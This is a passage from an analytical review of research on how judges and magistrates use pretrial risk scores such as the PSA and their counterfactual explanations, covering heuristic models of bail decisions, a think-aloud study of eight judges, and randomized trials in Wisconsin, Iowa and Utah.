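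Paper cases leave out the courtroom, so Dhami also studied decisions on real cases in two courts, and again concluded that the Matching Heuristic described them better than the two sums. Magistrates may also have little time or information to do more. Dhami cites a study of remand hearings in Wales in the early 1980s, in which 62 per cent of 209 hearings lasted less than two minutes. In a later study of three Welsh courts, magistrates heard more than the basic facts on the court's list in only a third of cases.

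Studies of other kinds of decision give similar evidence. Beebe's *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006) found that US judges decided trademark cases on a few factors, although they had to go through a long list. Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh (2011), in *Simply criminal*, showed 40 burglars photographs of houses and asked whether anyone was at home. The Matching Heuristic predicted the burglars' answers better than Franklin's rule did.

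### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

Manchanda and colleagues looked for simple rules in a much larger set of real decisions from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Under a 2019 court settlement, the county releases most people accused of misdemeanors without a bail hearing. The exceptions, including domestic violence cases and new charges against people already on pretrial release, go to a magistrate, who hears from the prosecution and a public defender. The magistrate then either grants a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or sets an amount that the defendant must pay or secure to be released.

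The researchers analysed 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, decided by 21 magistrates who refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of them. They proceeded in three steps:

1. For each magistrate, they found all the decision trees, up to five levels deep, that performed within 1 per cent of the best one. Such a collection is known as a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event.
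2. They removed every case that all the trees in the magistrate's set got wrong. This was about 18 per cent of cases overall, and between 2 and 33 per cent for individual magistrates.
3. They fitted a new tree to the cases that remained.

The new trees matched 75 to 100 per cent of each magistrate's remaining decisions, and at least 85 per cent for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues conclude that the magistrates "generally behave algorithmically". The evidence may be weaker than it looks from these percentages, for two reasons.

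Refusals were so common that a program that always answered "refuse" would be right in 82.5 per cent of cases. Before the researchers removed any cases, the best decision trees were right between 61 and 99 per cent of the time, and for 13 of the 21 magistrates they were right less often than that program.

This comparison slightly understates how well the trees did, because the researchers had set them to give grants and refusals equal weight, whereas a program that always predicts refusal gets every grant wrong. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the percentage of grants and the percentage of refusals that a model gets right. Always predicting refusal scores only 50 per cent on this measure. The final trees scored much higher, so they captured something about how the magistrates tell cases apart.

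The removal of cases is a bigger problem. The table shows its effect for four magistrates whose results the paper describes in detail.

| Magistrate | Accuracy of best tree, all cases | Accuracy of new tree, remaining cases | Balanced accuracy, remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 78% | 84% | 82% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 77% | 75% |
| Judge 4 | 66% | 92% | 93% |
| Judge 16 | 83% | 92% | 93% |

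Judge 4 went from one of the least predictable magistrates to one of the most predictable. Part of the improvement may come from the new trees, because the researchers penalized complexity less when fitting them. But removing the cases that no good tree can explain inevitably makes the remaining decisions look more rule-bound. If a tree gets 90 per cent of the remaining cases right, it gets only about 74 per cent of all cases right when the removed ones count as failures.

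Manchanda and colleagues defend removing these cases by arguing that they were noise. They read the records of 100 and found a reason for each. Some were simple errors, such as a form with two incompatible kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county that were missing from the data. The rest depended on details that emerged at the hearing. For instance, two defendants faced the same class of family assault charge and had similar records, but one attack was much more violent, and that defendant did not get a personal bond.

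A wrongly ticked box is noise, but a magistrate who considers how violent an attack was is exercising judgment. In one case, almost identical to Daniel's hospital stay, the defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody somewhere else, and the magistrate granted the bond. Removing such cases also removes some of the best evidence that magistrates do more than apply a formula. The researchers also don't report reading a similar sample of cases that the trees predicted correctly, in which the magistrates may have mentioned just as many details.

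The study's figures on consistency also need care. The researchers matched each case with two similar ones, one before the same magistrate and one before a different magistrate. They report that the results agreed 76 per cent of the time when the magistrate was the same, but only about 55 per cent of the time when the magistrates were different, which they call close to random guessing. They assume that chance agreement is 50 per cent, but if every magistrate refused 82.5 per cent of bonds, two cases picked at random would have the same result 71 per cent of the time (0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71).

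By that standard, 76 per cent is only slightly better than chance, and the researchers had already removed many of the decisions that broke a magistrate's usual pattern. The 55 per cent is odder, since it is well below chance. This could happen if some magistrates refuse far more often than others, or if the matched cases were not typical. A fairer baseline would use each magistrate's own refusal rate.

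Even so, the magistrates probably do differ. The trees for Judge 16 were wrong in about 6 per cent of that magistrate's remaining cases but much more often in those of Judges 1 and 8. The trees for Judges 9 and 4 predict different decisions in 94 per cent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. The paper presents this, its most dramatic example, as disagreement between the judges, but the two never decided the same cases.

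### Why a rule that predicts need not be the rule in use

A model can predict a judge's decisions very well without describing how she makes them. Suppose a magistrate gives a serious offence five points and each of four other facts one point, and makes a punitive decision at five points or more. The other facts add up to at most four points, so her decision is punitive only when the offence is serious, and always when it is. She considers all five facts every time, but someone who sees only her decisions would conclude that she considers only the offence.

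Correlated cues also make it hard to tell which ones a decision-maker used. Dhami cites a finding that Welsh magistrates agreed with the prosecution's request 95 per cent of the time. They may have followed the prosecutor, or they may have looked at the same facts and reached the same view. In the second case, the request would predict their decisions even if they had ignored it.

This problem appears in the Harris County study. Judge 1's Rashomon set had 1,188 trees that performed about equally well. For Judge 17, one good tree used the defendant's age, while another used a medical condition instead. At most one of these trees can match how the magistrate actually decided, and the decisions alone do not show which. The researchers try to get around this by averaging each variable's importance over many models. This makes the list of important variables more stable, but it still does not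 show what the magistrate was thinking.

Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, raised a similar objection to the 2001 article on English magistrates by Dhami and her supervisor, Peter Ayton. He applied their fitting procedure to simulated data and showed that the conclusions they drew from it were invalid. One problem, as Leiser and Schatzberg explain, was that the Matching Heuristic had an extra setting, the number of cues to search, which the researchers could adjust to fit the data.

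Leiser and Schatzberg tried to make the comparison fairer. They took 639 closed cases from two Israeli traffic judges and fitted both the heuristic and the weighted sums with the number of variables that worked best for each. They also tested the models on cases they had not used for fitting. This time the heuristic did slightly worse than the weighted sums, but it used only a fraction of the variables. They wanted to compare the models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

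A few cues are often enough to predict much of what judges decide, but the evidence doesn't show that judges use only one cue. They may consider other facts that change the outcome only occasionally.

### What a judge would look for in an explanation

If a judge relies mainly on two or three cues, she will probably look for them in an explanation too. For example, a magistrate who decides mainly by the seriousness of the offence and the prosecutor's request would learn about neither from Daniel's list of influential factors, which names his pending charge and his missed hearing. The PSA does not use the prosecutor's request. She may well find nothing she can use in the list and decide as she would have without it. This is an inference from how judges decide, since no judge in these studies received an explanation.

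Courts could choose explanations that mention the cues judges care about, but those cues vary from judge to judge. In Harris County, age was important in the models for all 21 magistrates and the number of previous warrants in those for 19, but the other important cues differed a good deal. A standard list of factors would therefore suit some magistrates better than others. An explanation that matches a judge's habits may also do little good. If she already gives the current charge too much weight, an explanation that emphasizes the charge will hold her attention without correcting her error. An explanation that mentions a missed hearing she overlooked could correct it, but only if she pays attention to it.

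Asking judges what they want to see may not solve this either. The English magistrates' rankings suggest that many would name legally approved cues, which don't always predict their decisions. To find out which explanations its judges use, a court would do better to vary the explanations and see whether the decisions change.

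## Do judges understand the explanations and risk figures they are shown?

To test whether judges use explanations, Yacoby and colleagues had eight sitting judges decide a case, read a counterfactual explanation and decide again. This is the most direct study found of how judges understand such explanations. All eight judges first took the imagined changes in the explanations for real ones. After the researchers corrected this mistake, the judges ignored the explanations. Research on how judges read probabilities and error rates covers many more judges, but most of it records what they prefer or decide, which is weak evidence of what they understand.

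### Eight judges thinking aloud

Four of the judges came from a state in the Mountain region and four from a state in the Southwest. They had been on the bench for 3 to 26.5 years, and all of them worked in districts that use the PSA, so only the explanations were new to them. The researchers interviewed each judge on Zoom for about an hour and asked them to think aloud as they read and decided cases. The judges completed 4.4 cases on average.

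The researchers based the cases on real ones from a county in Iowa, keeping only men charged with nonviolent offences and inventing their names, races and dates of birth. For each defendant, a judge saw the charge, the risk factors, and the PSA's scores and recommendation. The recommendation was a letter from A (release without conditions) to F (no release). The judge chose a letter, saw the explanation, and could then choose again.

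As in Daniel's case, each statement in an explanation paired one changed fact with the new recommendation. The researchers' training example was Jay McGrath, an invented 23-year-old charged with public intoxication. He had missed at least two hearings in the past two years and another one before that, and he had served a sentence. The recommendation was D, a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. His explanation contained four statements:

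| Imagined change | New recommendation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| One recent missed hearing, not two or more | B | One phone call a month |
| No prior sentence to incarceration | C | One meeting a month |
| Aged 21 or 22, not 23 or older | E | Electronic monitoring or home detention, weekly meetings, curfew |
| A charge pending at the time of the offence | F | No release |

The PSA's points show where such jumps come from. McGrath has six of the seven points that count toward the missed-court score, which give him a score of 5. A pending charge would add the seventh point and raise his score to 6, and New Jersey's matrix, which the researchers' version resembled, recommends against releasing anyone with a 6. The judges could not see this because the researchers had left out the matrix, which shows how the recommendation depends on the scores. The researchers' explanations covered the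 facts from which the PSA calculates those scores.

### What the judges made of the explanations

Before they saw any explanation, the judges paid more attention to the case than to the scores. They looked first at the class of the charge and the violence flag, then scanned the risk factors for anything odd, and then read the recommendation. One judge claimed to never look at the PSA's recommendations in court and called the tool "totally, totally not valid for domestic violence cases". Another followed the recommendations when the scores were very high or very low, and a third followed them in close cases for consistency.

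Not everyone who regularly used the PSA understood its scores. One judge objected that a young defendant with no record had a new-arrest score of 2 although he faced only one charge. The judge seems to have thought the score was a count of charges, but it is a prediction, and being 22 or younger is enough to get a 2. Another judge had understood from the training that judges were to follow the PSA's recommendations during a pilot. But one of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered the trainers telling judges that the decision remained theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

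The judges almost always took the explanations as new information about the defendant and revised their decisions accordingly. If a statement mentioned a pending charge, they wanted to know what the charge was. That makes sense for a real charge, but the PSA adds the same points for any pending charge, so the answer would not have helped them understand the model. Explanations with changes in both directions confused the judges most, since a defendant's record cannot be both better and worse than before. One judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?"

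The interviewers then explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, and the judges lost interest. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?", which became the paper's title. Another felt even more confident in the original decision, although the explanation had just listed ways the recommendation could easily have been different.

After the first four interviews, the researchers wondered whether the judges had largely ignored the explanations because they hadn't been told how to use them. The researchers had deliberately left this out to avoid influencing the judges. They gave the other four judges a live presentation with suggestions, such as checking what the PSA would recommend if the judge thought a missed hearing should count for less. When asked, all four could explain the statements back to the researchers, but they also largely ignored the explanations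 when working on the cases.

All eight judges had also passed the short comprehension test about changed cases, though half of them needed a second try at one of its three questions, apparently because they had read the wrong line. But they could read the answers off the screen without understanding why it showed those answers. Their misreading of the explanations emerged only when they thought aloud. If researchers had recorded only the judges' choices, they would have seen decisions change after the judges read an explanation, and might have counted that as a success.

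One judge saw a possible use for the explanations. If one small change moved the recommendation by several levels, the judge would wonder what was wrong with the PSA and ask someone to explain it. The researchers had hoped for this reaction. But the judge's first worry was that the original recommendation might be too lenient, so a defendant could be given stricter conditions because the tool looked unreliable.

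The same judge might also use the statements to decide what to ask at a hearing, such as whether someone who missed hearings long ago has since had treatment. In Daniel's case, such a question could reveal the hospital stay. Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask the model such questions themselves instead of giving them a long list of changes.

### Why did the judges ignore them?

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was the cause. Law students learn to ask whether the plaintiff would still have been harmed if the defendant had acted more reasonably. A counterfactual explanation is meant to show how the model works, and it changes the defendant's record rather than the defendant's action. By the time of the arrest, the defendant could no longer change that record.

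One of the study's examples counts against this idea. In an employment discrimination case, a judge may have to ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about someone of another race. The judge imagines changing a fact about a person to find out how the manager decides, and a counterfactual explanation uses the same method to show how the PSA works. Judges therefore already know this kind of reasoning, even if they did not recognize it here. All the participants also had legal training, so the study cannot show whether doctors or accountants would have done better.

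The layout probably explains much of the initial misreading. The explanations appeared in red boxes, like the PSA's actual output, and listed the changes as "Option 1" and "Option 2", as if the judge had to pick one. The judges were then asked for a decision again, and people who are asked the same question twice may reasonably assume that something has changed. But the layout does not explain why the judges still had no use for the statements once they understood them.

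A simpler reason may be that the judges had already decided, mostly based on the charge and the record. A judge who has not relied on the recommendation has no reason to change her mind when she learns that it could easily have been different. The statements also did not favor a stricter or a more lenient decision. McGrath's, for example, showed that he was close to both a monthly phone call and detention. Keeping the original decision may well have been right, but the study did not measure which decisions were right.

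Researchers could test this explanation by showing some judges the statements together with the recommendation, before they decide. But this could make judges worse at correcting a mistaken recommendation, since in the apartment-price experiments, people who made their own estimate first were better at correcting the model's error.

The judges also had very little practice with the explanations. They were used to the PSA without them, and four or five cases are not enough to form a new habit. The extra training did not change their decisions, which counts against lack of practice as the reason, but it was only one presentation. Finally, the evidence comes from what judges told researchers about their thinking. People are often wrong about why they decide as they do, and judges may want to play down a tool they see as a threat to their independence.

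### What eight judges can establish

If a share p of judges like these would change a decision because of a counterfactual explanation, the probability that none of eight would do so is (1 − p)⁸. This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.31, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the true share is about 31 per cent. If one judge in four would change a decision, a sample of eight would include no such judge about one time in ten.

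Counting decisions instead of judges gives about 35 cases and lowers the bound to about 8 per cent. That calculation assumes the decisions are independent, but a judge who considers hypothetical records irrelevant in one case will probably think so in the next.

The study provides stronger evidence about the misreading, because all eight judges misread the explanations at first. If fewer than 69 per cent of such judges would do so, the chance of all eight doing it would be below 5 per cent. We can therefore be fairly confident that most judges like these would initially misread this layout. But both calculations assume a random sample, and the researchers recruited judges by asking them directly and through referrals.

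### Judges and error rates

Judges had to deal with statistical evidence long before courts adopted risk scores. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to check whether scientific evidence is reliable before admitting it. The criteria include whether the expert's theory is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong, and how often the method is wrong.

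In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about these criteria. Only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and 4 per cent of error rates. These figures may understate judges' understanding, because part of the survey was a telephone interview, and explaining a term on the phone is harder than applying it with an expert's report in hand. The figures are also a quarter of a century old, but the difficulty with error rates seems to have persisted for some time. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) cites earlier research in which judges found error rates hard to understand and used them less than the other criteria.

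Judges can act on a criterion without fully understanding it. In *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002) surveyed federal judges in 1991, before *Daubert*, and in 1998, after it. Judges in the later survey were more likely to scrutinize expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it. Gatowski and colleagues surveyed different judges, so the two studies are only loosely comparable, but the comparison suggests that judges took on their new duty to screen expert testimony whether or not they had mastered the science.

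Some judges understand error rates. In *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, an interview study, one judge recalled asking a firearms expert for his error rate. The expert answered "zero", because every defendant he had testified about had been convicted. The judge saw that convictions did not show how accurate the method was, and let the expert say only that the bullet more likely than not came from the gun. A judge can also ask about the error rate of a risk score, for example by asking how many people labelled "high risk" came to every hearing.

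The likelihood ratio, which forensic scientists often recommend for reporting results, is harder to interpret. It compares how probable a finding is under two accounts of the case:

LR = P(finding | prosecution's account) / P(finding | defence's account)

Multiplying this ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds that the prosecution is right. Suppose 10,001 people could equally well have left a DNA trace. Before the test, the odds that a particular suspect left it are 1 to 10,000. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Someone who reads the ratio as "1,000 to 1 that he did it" would wrongly put the probability at about 99.9 per cent.

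*Current state*, a review of how experts assess DNA results, describes a study by Bali and Martire in which laypeople read a whole expert report. Their assessments did not differ significantly whether the conclusion was a likelihood ratio, a verbal phrase or a category. Earlier studies, whose participants read only excerpts, had found that the format did matter. The laypeople may have paid more attention to the rest of the report, so the result does not show that they understood likelihood ratios.

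It is disputed whether findings about laypeople apply to judges. Courts often assume that judges handle difficult evidence better than jurors do. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (Steiner-Dillon, 2019) reviewed the research and concluded that judges avoid some errors more often, but the differences are mostly small and judges have little advantage with complex evidence from outside the law. If this is right, studies of jurors are a reasonable, if imperfect, guide to judges.

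### The same risk in different words

A tool can describe the same risk as "26 per cent likely to be violent" or "74 per cent likely to be nonviolent", and anyone who fully understands both should make the same decision after reading either. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment by Scurich and John in which the "violent" wording led to more decisions to commit a person to an institution.

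Even trained professionals react to differences in how a risk is expressed. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a survey of clinical psychologists, describes an earlier study in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like him would be violent than if they read that he was "20% likely" to be violent. The suggested explanation was that 20 people are easier to picture than a percentage.

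Jurors and other laypeople show similar effects:

- Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarizes an experiment by Varela and colleagues (2014) with people reporting for jury duty. They read the same score on the Static-99R, an instrument for people convicted of sexual offences, as a category, as a comparison with other offenders or as a reoffending rate. How risky the offender seemed to them depended on the format.
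- In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, 155 former jurors predicted the most violence when nobody gave them an absolute rate of reoffending.
- Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, found that participants overestimated the risk in every format. In a second study, mostly of undergraduates, the researchers tried ways of helping people apply the numbers, and participants still overestimated the risk, though by slightly less.

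A judge who sees only "4 out of 6" on the PSA isn't told how often people with that score miss court. She may well guess that most of them do, but in Multnomah County only about 35 per cent did.

### What practitioners do with a number in front of them

People who are shown the rearrest rate for a risk score may not adopt it as their own estimate. Ruback and colleagues tested this with 200 people who work in Pennsylvania's criminal courts, including 24 judges. They read summaries of six real cases and estimated how likely each offender was to be arrested again within three years. They then saw each offender's score on a new risk scale and the percentage of people with that score who had been arrested again, and made a second estimate.

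| Case | Rearrest rate for that score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

In the second drug case, participants were shown a rate of 26 per cent, highlighted in yellow, but still put the risk at 50 per cent on average. Across all the cases, they changed only 45 per cent of their estimates.

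Ruback and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the cause, because the averages that changed significantly moved toward the true rate. But those averages would also have moved that way if participants had understood only that the score was low. The researchers suggest that participants may instead have trusted their own expertise more than the scale, noticed that the scale used facts they had already read, or thought that the offender was an exception.

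However, exceptions should fall both above and below the rate for an offender's score, and all six final averages were above it. There may be a good reason for this too, because all six offenders had gone to state prison and may have been worse risks than others with the same scores. The study cannot show whether participants misunderstood the rate or understood it and disagreed. To find out, the researchers could also have asked participants how many of 100 people with that score were arrested again.

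### What judges prefer

Ruback and colleagues also varied how much participants learned about the scale. Some saw only the total score, some also saw the factors that had earned points, and some saw all eight factors with the possible and actual points. Some saw the rearrest rates in a graph and others in a table. At the end, everyone compared all six versions, and they preferred the full information and the graph. They rated ease of understanding from 1 to 5, giving the full versions about 3.7 and the score-only versions about 3.0.

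The amount of information had no significant effect on the participants' estimates, and the choice of graph or table made only a small difference in the burglary cases. People who said the full version was easier to understand may have understood it better, but their view of the risk did not change. The researchers caution that the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and they don't report the judges' results separately.

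Another study of judges, also called *Communicating violence risk*, had a similar result. In it, 403 US judges considered a hypothetical case of involuntary commitment to a psychiatric hospital. Of the formats for predicting violence, they rated categories such as "high risk" as the most useful, but no format led to stricter rulings than the others. Only about 18 per cent of the judges contacted took part, so those with an interest in the subject may be overrepresented.

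Giving judges the categories they prefer might make the advice harder for them to question. A category is easy to read, but it does not show the cutoff behind it or how many people in the group will fail.

Judges also care about who provides a prediction. Palo Alto University's *Judicial Preferences Regarding Expert Evidence in Violence Risk Assessment* describes a study of 35 Canadian cases in which judges repeatedly raised concerns about experts who lacked the right qualifications or experience. Checking credentials is sensible for someone who can't check the science, but it doesn't work well with a printed score, which comes without a witness to question.

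### Lawyers and newer AI explanations

The papers found from 2025 and 2026 deal with lawyers and legal scholars rather than judges, and few test understanding. For *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals, three practising advocates rated 100 explanations for clarity, usefulness and "linking". Such ratings show whether lawyers like an explanation, but not whether they could use it to spot a wrong prediction.

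Other researchers want explanations to look more like legal reasoning. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that current methods serve the people who build AI systems. Lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but in one line of research they received passages of text in which the AI had marked the fragments that mattered most to its classification. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) proposes explanations in the form of arguments, though it only hypothesizes that these are better.

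This approach fits the advice of Yacoby and colleagues to match explanations to the way users reason. But the judges in their study learned to read the counterfactual statements within an hour and still saw no use for them, so an unfamiliar format may not be the main obstacle. An explanation written like a legal argument might also persuade a judge when the advice is wrong. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) examines part of this problem, using a questionnaire that showed legal scholars several types of explanation, followed by interviews. Its research questions included how well the scholars understood the explanations and whether their legal reasoning changed when the system had flagged someone wrongly.

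## Do judges follow the algorithm's advice?

Judges may follow a recommendation even when they have no use for the explanation that comes with it, but studies of real cases suggest that they do so only some of the time. In two randomized trials of the PSA, judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in about six more cases per hundred than judges who did not see it. They still went against it in a quarter of cases in Wisconsin and about half in Utah. The Wisconsin trial found no significant change in the number of mistakes, but this does not rule out over-reliance, because bad advice may have spoiled some good decisions while good advice corrected some bad ones.

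### One judge in Wisconsin

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomized trial of a risk score in real criminal cases. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered new cases in order of arrival. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout with the defendant's PSA scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal record they were based on. The judge got no printout in the other cases. Prosecutors filing charges could not influence the numbers, so in effect chance decided which cases came with advice.

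At the first hearing after the arrest, the judge chose between a signature bond, a written promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant had to deposit with the court. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the lawyers added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The trial therefore measured what the PSA added to this information. Raji and Liu (2025) note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part.

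In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 defendants, counting only the first arrest of each. Staff had calculated the PSA for every case, even when the judge did not see it, so the researchers could compare the recommendation with the decision in both halves of the trial.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
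|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and granted | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail recommended and set | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond granted | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

When the judge and the recommendation differed, the judge was usually the more lenient of the two.

### Agreement is not influence

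A judge who looks at the same criminal record that the PSA uses will often reach the same answer independently, so the 75.5 per cent does not measure how often the judge followed the PSA.

Suppose a judge sees a tool's advice in 1,000 cases and agrees with it in 700. If she would have agreed in 680 of them without seeing it, the advice raised her agreement by only 20 cases, or 2 per cent of the total. That is a net figure, so she may have moved toward the advice in 50 cases and away from it in 30, perhaps because a harsh recommendation annoyed her. Researchers cannot work out the 680 from these 1,000 decisions alone. They need similar cases that she decided without the advice, which a randomized trial provides.

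In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases when the judge was not shown the PSA. Showing the PSA reduced that share by almost a fifth, or 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA in this trial followed it 70 per cent of the time. But in the table from Ben-Michael and colleagues, 70 per cent is the rate of agreement in cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation, so the other 30 per cent were not rejections of advice. When the judge had seen the recommendation, the judge went against it in 24.5 per cent of cases.

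The PSA seems to have changed which defendants had to pay cash bail without changing how many did. The judge granted exactly 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial, so the change doesn't show up in the totals. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 15 per cent of cases without the printout and 11 per cent with it. Both differences are in the direction of the advice, though the second is small enough to be chance.

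Imai and colleagues found some evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient toward women, whatever their risk, and stricter toward men with high scores. It appeared to widen an existing gap in how the judge treated men and women, and had no substantial effect on racial differences. They call these results suggestive, and only 400 of the defendants were women.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

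It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better. At such a hearing, a judge can mistakenly grant a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or set cash bail for someone who would have come back on a signature alone. Court records show only the first kind of mistake, because nobody observes what a person who had to post bail would have done without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

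One simple remedy is to assume that people who had to post bail would have behaved like people with the same score who didn't have to. This assumption fails if the judge had a reason for treating them differently, such as a threat described in the police officer's account. They would then be riskier than others with the same score, and the researchers would count sound decisions as mistakes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around the problem by using the randomization. Let Y be 1 if a defendant would miss court after a signature bond and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the judge sets cash bail and 0 if not. The share of invisible mistakes is then

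P(Y = 0, D = 1) = P(Y = 0) − P(Y = 0, D = 0)

The last term is the share of all defendants who received a signature bond and came back, which is in the records. P(Y = 0), the share who would have come back on a signature bond, is unknown. But because the cases were assigned at random, it should be the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract the equation for one half from the equation for the other. They do not know how many invisible mistakes the judge made, but they can estimate how many more or fewer the judge made with the PSA.

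Imai and colleagues published enough counts for a rough version of this calculation. Without the PSA, 218 people with signature bonds missed court and 487 came back. With it, 221 missed court and 484 came back. As a share of all cases, visible mistakes rose by about 0.2 percentage points. Successful signature bonds fell by about 0.6 points, so invisible mistakes must have risen by the same amount. The total increase in mistakes is less than one point and could easily be due to chance.

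Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, likewise found no significant improvement in missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. But the margin of error in the rough calculation is about seven percentage points either way, so a trial of this size could have missed a reduction of five mistakes per hundred cases, which would make the tool well worth having.

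The researchers also asked what would have happened if the county had always followed the PSA's recommendations. The trial included no cases decided by the PSA alone, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, for missed court dates and new violent arrests, the recommendations would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. This was mainly because the PSA called for cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers also tested a large language model as a substitute, and it did worse than the judge too.

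Following the advice more faithfully would probably not have helped in this court. This conclusion assumes that an unnecessary bail order is as bad as a missed hearing or a new crime. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is considered serious enough. A county with a different matrix could also get a different result.

### Two more trials, in Iowa and Utah

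Polk County, Iowa, began testing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in January 2018 (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018, *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*). *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI assistance for law students, summarizes the results, which Danser and colleagues reported in a 2023 working paper. The PSA moved decisions toward both extremes, as judges released more people without any payment and also set more high money bonds. Reoffending did not change. There were signs that more people missed court, for which Danser and colleagues offered several competing explanations.

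The Utah trial is much larger. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where each defendant was randomly assigned to have the PSA shown to judges or not. These judges held no hearing, so neither defendants nor lawyers could speak. They logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record they looked up and, for about half of the defendants, the PSA. "Release" in the table means that the judge did not require cash bail. The fourth row and the totals are derived from the other figures.

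| | Judges did not see the PSA | Judges saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended and granted | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, cash bail set | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended but granted | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release neither recommended nor granted | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Total agreement | 42.3% | 48.3% |

Agreement rose by six points, about as much as in Dane County, but here the changes in judges' decisions did not cancel out. Judges released 18.3 per cent of defendants when they did not have the PSA and 23.6 per cent when they did, a difference far too large to be chance in groups of this size. Even when judges saw a PSA recommendation to release, they followed it for only 28 per cent of defendants, compared with the 20 per cent they released when they did not see the recommendation.

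The Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the PSA, while the Utah judges were usually harsher. One possible reason is that the Utah judges read a police officer's account without hearing anyone respond to it. But the two places also have different laws, judges and rules for turning scores into recommendations, and the trials cannot separate these possible causes.

The Utah judges may have had good reasons for some of their harshness. In cases where the PSA recommended release but the judge had not seen it, police rearrested 9.8 per cent of the people released and 14 per cent of those given cash bail within two years. Perhaps the judges noticed signs of risk that the PSA does not use. But cash bail may itself have made rearrest more likely, for instance if people lost their jobs while in jail. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons cannot show which decisions were right.

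Imai and colleagues use the trial to argue that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, not what difference bail would make. They divide defendants into four groups: police would rearrest some with or without bail, some only without bail, some only with bail, and some in neither case. A high score cannot distinguish defendants whose rearrest bail would prevent from those whom police would rearrest either way. A judge who refuses to set bail for a high-risk defendant may fully accept the score but doubt that bail would do any good. Studies that count overrides would record this as a disagreement with the tool.

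### What happened when courts adopted the tools

Most of the evidence comes from places that adopted a tool without a randomized trial. Researchers have to compare decisions before and after the tool was adopted, or defendants on either side of a cutoff. These studies cover more judges and longer periods than randomized trials do, but other changes in the court can distort the results.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, hoping to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they detected no fall in incarceration and no improvement in public safety. A working-paper version also reported that judges appeared to use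 the scores less over time.

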